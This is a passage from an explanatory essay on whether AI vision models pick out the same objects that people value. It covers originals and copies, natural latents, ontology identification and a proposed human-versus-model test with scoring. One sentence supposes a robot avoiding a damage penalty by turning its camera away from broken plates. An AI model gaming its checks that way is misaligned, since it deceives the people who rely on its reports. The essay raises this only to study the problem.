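Both groups preferred the original bone and rock, but only the Americans reliably preferred the original sweater. Both groups must have understood which sweater was the original, but they differed in how much they cared that a celebrity had worn it. A robot could therefore divide a scene into the same objects as people do and still be wrong about how much people value them.

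The body may not be what makes a living individual irreplaceable. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that seemed to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought that more of the hamster's physical properties than its memories would carry over to the copy. Scientific American reports that most expected the second hamster to have the same broken tooth, but about half doubted that it shared the first one's memories. About 70 per cent doubted this when the experimenters introduced the hamster by name.

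These findings show that identifying the bodies in a scene does not identify what people value, but they also show why a system needs to track bodies over time. The blanket and its copy look the same and differ only in their histories. To know a blanket's history, someone has to have kept track of it or trust a person who has. A network that groups things by appearance cannot represent this difference, while one that follows an object along its path could at least record that this is the blanket the child slept with.

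### Whether different learners arrive at the same units

Designers may not need to supply people's units if any good learner in the same world would find them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a limited version of this. A latent variable is something a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Bob could be a neural network. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be certain that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whatever he uses, provided that his variable fully explains how the two parts are related. Hers must meet two conditions:

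- Mediation: for someone who knows the variable, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either part is enough by itself to work out the variable.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The 2024 essay's example is a wooden chair. From the chair's shape and the position and orientation of one leg, a viewer can work out roughly where every other part is. Once the viewer knows the chair's position and orientation, only small vibrations in the parts are left, and these are roughly independent. The chair's position and orientation are therefore a natural latent over its parts, and its shape is a natural latent over different times. This is close to the idea of a body that moves as a whole, which ZWM also uses to predict video.

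In outline, the proof starts from redundancy, which means that each of the two parts contains the information in Alice's variable. Bob's variable must contain everything the two parts have in common, because otherwise it would not fully explain how they are related. It therefore contains Alice's variable, perhaps along with much else. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either part as his variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from each.

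The result still holds approximately when the two conditions fail slightly. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always gives the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first answer (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first answer.

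The result can fail if Alice's and Bob's predictions differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* presents a counterexample involving two strings of a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the second string copies the first, and Bob is almost sure that they are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2^50. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million. Yet Alice's natural latent contains the whole string, and Bob's contains nothing. Constructing the variables differently gives some protection, but the guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows. This matters especially for hidden objects, because the IntPhys 2 results show that people and video models are far from agreeing about them.

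Even with perfect agreement, the theorem would not determine how many points the plates are worth. While the robot carries the stack, the position of any one plate reveals the positions of the others, so the stack has a natural latent. Each plate also has one over its own parts. Readers of the 2024 essay raised the same problem about dogs: grey, three-legged dogs share a natural latent just as dogs in general do, and no learner could store every such combination. One reply is that some latents hold over much larger parts of the world than others and are therefore more worth learning. By that standard, plates would be more worth learning than stacks, since a plate keeps its shape for years and a stack may last less than a day.

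Another reader objected that one can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" fails the redundancy condition when the parts are atoms. Wentworth and Lorell can choose larger parts, but they had no general rule for choosing them. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* they describe natural latents as a low-level tool and expect everyday concepts such as "car" and "tree" to need more complicated structures built from several natural latents.

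The case of the original and the copy is harder still. No single look at a blanket reveals whether it is the one the child slept with, so being the original fails the redundancy condition unless each look includes some record of the past. A commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* makes the general point that people often care about things ordinary sensors cannot detect.

According to *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), the evidence shows that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge, but not to what extent. ZWM and DINOv3 learned from the same children's video and outlined objects about equally well, but ZWM was far better at following points. Networks that do agree may do so because they learned from similar photographs and videos, most of which people took and framed around what they find interesting.

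### When the model contains nothing that corresponds

The opposite worry is that a system may predict the world well without containing anything that people's values refer to. *Ontology identification* illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Suppose its designers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. The machine represents each carbon atom by the number 6, and its goal is to maximise the number of 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. If the machine later adopts a better model based on protons and neutrons, that model may contain no 6s. The goal would then refer to nothing, although the world would contain as much diamond as before.

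A more efficient representation of the same things can remove the units that a value was defined on, even if the physics doesn't change. If engineers wrote a penalty that counted damaged slots and then replaced the slot model with one that has no slots, such as V-JEPA 2, the penalty would have nothing to count. They could instead define the penalty by what the camera shows, but then the robot could avoid it by turning the camera away from the broken plates.

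*Ontology identification* considers several remedies. The machine could ask its programmers whenever its goal's meaning was unclear, but it would first have to find the programmers in its new model. Its designers could inspect the model and reconnect the goal by hand after every major change. Or they could restrict the machine to models in which things like diamonds naturally appear as separate items. Slots are a restriction of this kind. They give engineers a list of things to inspect, but a slot that covers two people or half a dog is a poor unit to attach a value to.

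Reconnecting a goal can also mean deciding what to value. The diamond machine would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that people value in persons. Knowing more about chimpanzee brains would not settle how much to care about chimpanzees.

The worry may be overstated for household objects. Li and colleagues' probe found information in DINOv2 about which patches belong to the same object, although nobody had built objects into the network. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that the supposed single problem is really many problems, which vary widely in difficulty. One group concerns how finely a model divides things. The plates example belongs to this group and looks manageable, because a robot that represents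 each plate can also represent the stack. The harder case is a robot that represents only stacks, because nothing in its model corresponds to the single plate its owner cares about.

Researchers also disagree about whether a program could learn the right connections from a limited set of factual questions, such as whether a plate is broken. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where the program would get information about values if borderline cases depend on values but the questions were chosen to avoid them. One reader replied that it comes from assuming there is a true boundary for the program to find. That assumption is plausible for a plate in one piece or in fifty, but less so for a cup that someone has glued back together with a new handle, because its owner may never have decided whether it is still the same cup.

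## How the match between human and machine units could be tested

Researchers have to show people and machines the same scenes to find out whether both divide the world in the same way. Several groups have done this with infants and networks. Their studies show how to make the comparison fair, although they did not measure what people value.

### Infants and networks with the same stimuli

In *Perception of an object's global shape*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022) gave the same videos to 82 infants aged 6 to 12 months and to seven computer models. They tested whether infants judge shape by an object's skeleton, the set of lines running down the middle of its parts, as in a stick figure. A fat and a thin version of the same figure have different outlines but share a skeleton.

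Infants first habituated to one unfamiliar object that turned back and forth, then saw two new objects in alternation. Both had a new surface, and one also had a new skeleton. In the first experiment, 25 of 34 infants looked longer at the object with the new skeleton. In the second, the parts kept the same rough arrangement, which made the skeletons more alike, and 33 of 48 infants looked longer at the object with the new skeleton.

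The models went through a similar procedure. The researchers attached a small network to each model and trained it to redraw the video from the model's output, stopping when the error had fallen by half, the same rule as for the infants' looking time. The error on the new objects then took the place of looking time. Infants and models received the same kind of score:

score = (N − H) / [(N − H) + (F − H)]

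The score is (N − H) / ((N − H) + (F − H)), where N is the response to the new skeleton, F the response to the familiar skeleton, and H the response at the end of habituation. Looking times of 9 seconds for N, 6 for F and 5 for H give 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, where chance is 0.5. The score can fall outside the range 0 to 1 when F is below H. If F were 4 seconds, the score would be 4 / (4 − 1) = 1.33.

The model that computes skeletons came closest to the infants. Four trained image networks did worse, including one trained on the SAYCam children's videos, and none of them beat chance in the second experiment. To check whether the procedure explained these poor results, Ayzenberg and Lourenco tested whether the models could match objects by surface instead. Three of the four networks beat chance with the first set of objects, and all four did with the second, so the procedure could detect what the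 networks had learned. The comparison was still slightly uneven, because habituation adjusted an extra layer in the simpler models that the image networks did not have.

Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* compares toddlers and models on realistic pictures, silhouettes, blurred pictures, figures built from simple solids, and isolated patches of detail. In the task, described in *Learning from infant perspective*, also from Indiana University, a child hears a word and picks the matching item from a few alternatives. The children did about as well with silhouettes as with realistic pictures, and worse with the other three. Larger models generally did better, but their success depended heavily on the kind of picture. Because every kind of picture covers the same eight categories, researchers can find out which cues toddlers and models each need. This matters because toddlers and models can get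 equal scores by different methods. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition* (2022) reports that networks matched people at recognizing distorted pictures, but children relied on shape and the networks did not.

The method used to test a network's embeddings can also change the result. Davidson, Orhan and Lake, in *Spatial Relation Categorization in Infants and Deep Neural Networks*, started from the finding that infants group pictures by "above" and "below" at three to four months, and by "between" at six to seven months. They gave networks three pictures at a time and checked whether the two showing the same relation had the most similar embeddings. The networks also tended to do worse on "between" than on "above" and "below". They did poorly on containment, such as a toy brick in a basket, but a simple classifier could identify that relation very accurately from the same embeddings.

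Looking time can miss information in the same way. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 101 awake two-month-olds as they looked at 36 pictures. The infants' brain responses distinguished animate from inanimate things, a difference that does not affect infants' looking until about ten months. The researchers also compared which pictures produced similar responses in the infants and in networks, and found that trained networks matched the infants better than untrained ones.

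### Collecting people's units

A full test would have four steps. Researchers would record people's units, extract the model's units, and show people and the model events that distinguish between the possible units. They would then train a system to protect one item and test what it protects afterwards. Methods exist for much of the first two steps, but the questions about value, the combined set of events and the protection task are proposals.

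To measure the units people see, researchers could adapt the task in which Adeli and colleagues asked adults whether two dots lay on the same object. The new version should include pictures in which the intended object is ambiguous, which Adeli and colleagues removed. It should leave out the tone that marked disagreement with existing outlines, since the tone may have taught people to follow those outlines. It should also use video as well as still pictures, with one dot in the first frame and one in the last, and ask whether both dots mark the same individual thing.

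A separate group would then rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mind if someone broke each item, swapped it for an identical copy, or split it up. Using different people keeps the answers about units from influencing the answers about value. Each item would come with a short history, such as "you have owned this mug for ten years", because a photograph cannot show why someone prefers an original.

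These ratings can reveal units that no outline would show. The numbers below are invented.

| Items | Loss of one part | Loss of everything | What people value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four plates | 5 | 20 | Each plate |
| A pair of gloves | 18 | 20 | The pair |
| A jigsaw puzzle | 15 | 20 | The whole puzzle |

Losing four plates is four times as bad as losing one, so each plate has its own value. Losing one glove is nearly as bad as losing both, although gloves are separate bodies that move independently.

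Researchers should also compare models with each age group separately. *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults* (Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of electrical brain activity from 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults. CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, already matched the eight-year-olds' responses, whereas networks trained on pictures without captions matched well only at later ages. A model might similarly share an adult's units but not a young child's. Researchers can compare infants' units with a model's by measuring how infants look and search, but infants cannot answer the questions about value.

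### Reading the model's units

The method has to suit the model, but it should always answer whether two marked points belong to the same object.

In a slot model, two points belong together if the same slot has the largest weight for both. For points in different frames, researchers can check whether the slot that held an object before it was hidden still holds it afterwards. *iSEE* (2026) already uses this check on videos of hidden objects and compares several slot models.

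With a motion predictor such as the one Aw and colleagues trained, researchers can poke two points in turn. They should count the points as one unit only if each poke moves both. If poking a saucer moves the cup on it but poking the cup leaves the saucer still, researchers should record the result as "one carries the other", and human participants should be able to give that answer too.

Testing DINO and similar networks requires a trained probe and a simpler comparison of how similar their embeddings are. Researchers should report both results, because the two methods would give different results for the same network. In Singal's tests, the extra difficulty of separating two objects of the same class was about twice as large with a trained probe as with similarity alone. Researchers should train the probe only on ordinary scenes, so that it can't learn the answers to the critical events.

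Researchers can inspect what a video-generating program draws next. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a test in which three balls disappear from view and must reappear in the same lanes, with the same colours and in the same number. In one example, Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth ball.

### Events that separate the possible units

In most scenes, a cup is a connected body, looks uniform and is made of the same material throughout, so a model can agree with people by using any of these properties to pick it out. A test needs events in which the properties give different answers. The table shows what a system that has learned to protect one item should protect after each event, depending on which property defines its units.

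| Event | Connected bodies | Similar appearance | Original material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone puts the protected cup on a matching saucer | Cup and saucer, while they stay together | Any matching china | The cup |
| A bear and its identical copy change places in closed boxes | The original bear | Either bear | The original bear |
| Someone takes a block toy apart, rebuilds it from spare blocks, and makes an identical toy from the old ones | Neither toy | Either toy | The toy made from the old blocks |
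| Someone divides a heap of sugar and replaces one half with fresh sugar | No definite item | Both halves | The half that stayed |

The first step would provide people's own answers. Children's attachment to their blankets suggests that many people would choose the original bear, but people might well disagree about the toy.

Every event needs to be paired with one that looks and moves almost the same. In the pair for the bear event, the boxes travel just as far but return to where they started. Both videos end with the same picture, so a viewer can tell which bear is in which box only from the earlier frames. The heap could be paired with a solid object that is coated in sugar and comes apart into two pieces.

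### Training a system to protect one item

The protection task would run in a simulator. A vision model with fixed weights turns the camera image into embeddings, and a small controller learns to act on them. The controller loses reward whenever the protected bear is damaged. The bear sometimes goes into a closed box, so remembering it is useful. Training never includes a copy of the bear, so protecting this particular bear and protecting anything that looks like it earn the same reward.

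After training, researchers show the system the bear and its copy changing places. Something then threatens both boxes, and the system has time to shield only one. If it reliably picks the original, its units track the individual. A system that relies on appearance should pick each box about equally often, while one that stores only the bear's first location should pick the copy's box. Researchers should repeat the training perhaps twenty times with different random starting values, because runs that do equally well in training may behave differently on this test.

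Researchers would also need a version of the system that receives no images, only each item's position and an identity label from the simulator. If that version shields the wrong box, the fault is in the task or the controller. This check serves the same purpose as surface matching in the infant study. Researchers could then replace the vision model, keeping the controller's design, to see whether the choice of box changes with the units read in the second step. If a probe can identify the original but the controller still shields the copy, the information is present but doesn't affect what the system protects.

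### Controls

Xie and Alanwar have already built several of the controls needed for tests with hidden objects, including a box that never held anything and a baseline that reuses the last view. The boxes have to move, because if they stay still, that baseline can succeed without tracking an object.

Other controls would change the lighting, the colours or the amount of movement without changing which bear is where. Xie and Alanwar's own work shows why such controls are needed. They tried six ways of reading V-JEPA 2 on three collections of video, beginning with films in which an object impossibly leaves a closed hand. The model's prediction error followed the amount of motion, never the moment that people rated as surprising.

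The displays should also be new to the viewer. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) adapts tests for young children to a model trained on SAYCam, but then gives the model further training on those kinds of task, and infants get no such training. Large commercial models may have seen thousands of videos of hidden balls and moving cups. New objects, a second rendering program and some real footage would make it harder for a model to succeed by recognizing the test. Designers should also keep some videos private and repeat the test as models improve. Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025) reported that preschoolers recognized objects much better than state-of-the-art models, but that result applied only to the models of the time.

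### Scoring

Raw agreement means little without knowing how often people agree with one another and how often a guess would agree. A simple score takes both into account:

score = (model's agreement with people − chance) / (people's agreement with each other − chance)

Suppose two people chosen at random agree on 90 per cent of pairs of points, chance agreement is 50 per cent, and the model agrees with a randomly chosen person on 74 per cent. The score is (74 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 24 / 40 = 0.60, so the model's agreement above chance is 60 per cent of the human level.

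The baseline is 50 per cent only if "same" and "different" answers are equally common. In Li and colleagues' test, always answering "different" would score 72.6 per cent, so MAE's score of 76.3 per cent is only 14 per cent of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

A model can score above 1. Suppose people share an opinion but make independent errors in reporting it, and agree with each other 90 per cent of the time. Each person must then give the shared answer about 94.7 per cent of the time, since 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90. A model that always gave the shared answer would therefore score (94.7 − 50) / 40 ≈ 1.12.

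Adeli and colleagues made a similar correction for reaction times. DINOv3's predictions correlated with people's times at only 0.35, but the times from two halves of the participants correlated with each other at only 0.42, so the model reached 83 per cent of the human level.

A model can score well on average and still fail on the few events that matter most. Suppose a test has 950 questions about ordinary scenes and 50 about bears that may have changed places. People agree with each other on 90 per cent of the questions of each kind, and chance agreement is 50 per cent.

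| Questions | Model agrees | Agreement (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary | 855 | 90.0 | 1.00 |
| 50 about the bears | 10 | 20.0 | −0.75 |
| All 1,000 | 865 | 86.5 | 0.91 |

The overall score looks excellent, but the model usually identifies the wrong bear. Singal similarly found that, on the real photographs in COCO, probes separated objects of the same class 10.5 percentage points less often than objects of different classes, and the gap grew to 27.8 points for small objects. Homes contain many small objects of the same class, such as cups and toys. Researchers should therefore publish a score for each kind of event and decide before the test which scores a system has to reach.

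The score becomes unstable when people disagree. If two people agree on the rebuilt toy only 55 per cent of the time, a change of 2 percentage points in the model's agreement shifts its score by 2 / 5 = 0.4. It would be better to report how people's answers split and check whether the model's answers split the same way.

Mistakes are worth comparing too, because a model could reach a toddler's overall score while confusing different objects from those the toddler confuses. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used six tasks to compare models that take pictures and text as input with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. More capable models matched children better on which tasks were hard, but on several tasks the smallest models best matched the wrong answers of the least able children.

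### What the results could decide

Spelke's view would gain support if infants followed connected bodies even in unfamiliar materials, while networks trained on comparable experience did so only when designers built in similar rules. Newborn chicks would provide a stricter test. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chambers that contained no solid objects. The food was grain because a heap of grain does not keep a fixed shape.

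To test whether networks need slots, or reserved places for objects, researchers could train two networks on the same video, with equal memory, and give slots to only one. If only the network with slots preserved its representation of the original bear, that would suggest slots are needed. If the network without slots did as well, and improved on the critical events as its predictions improved, the result would favour learning by prediction.

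The sceptics' case would be stronger if a harmless change of colour affected a viewer, whether infant or model, as much as swapping one object for another, or if the viewer failed whenever only an object's history could determine the answer. Success on events that depend on history would be hard to explain by visible features alone, though it would not show whether the viewer had learned to follow objects or could do so from the start.

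Even a perfect score would not show that a system cares about what people care about. Tan and colleagues make this distinction when they define "alignment" as a close match on some measure, not shared goals and values. A thief who wants the original bear has to tell it from the copy as reliably as the child who owns it. In the protection task, the designers choose what to reward, so the system's behaviour shows which bear it has learned to associate with the reward, but not whether it would protect that bear without the reward. Success with bears and cups also would not show that a system could recognize a person, a home or a promise.
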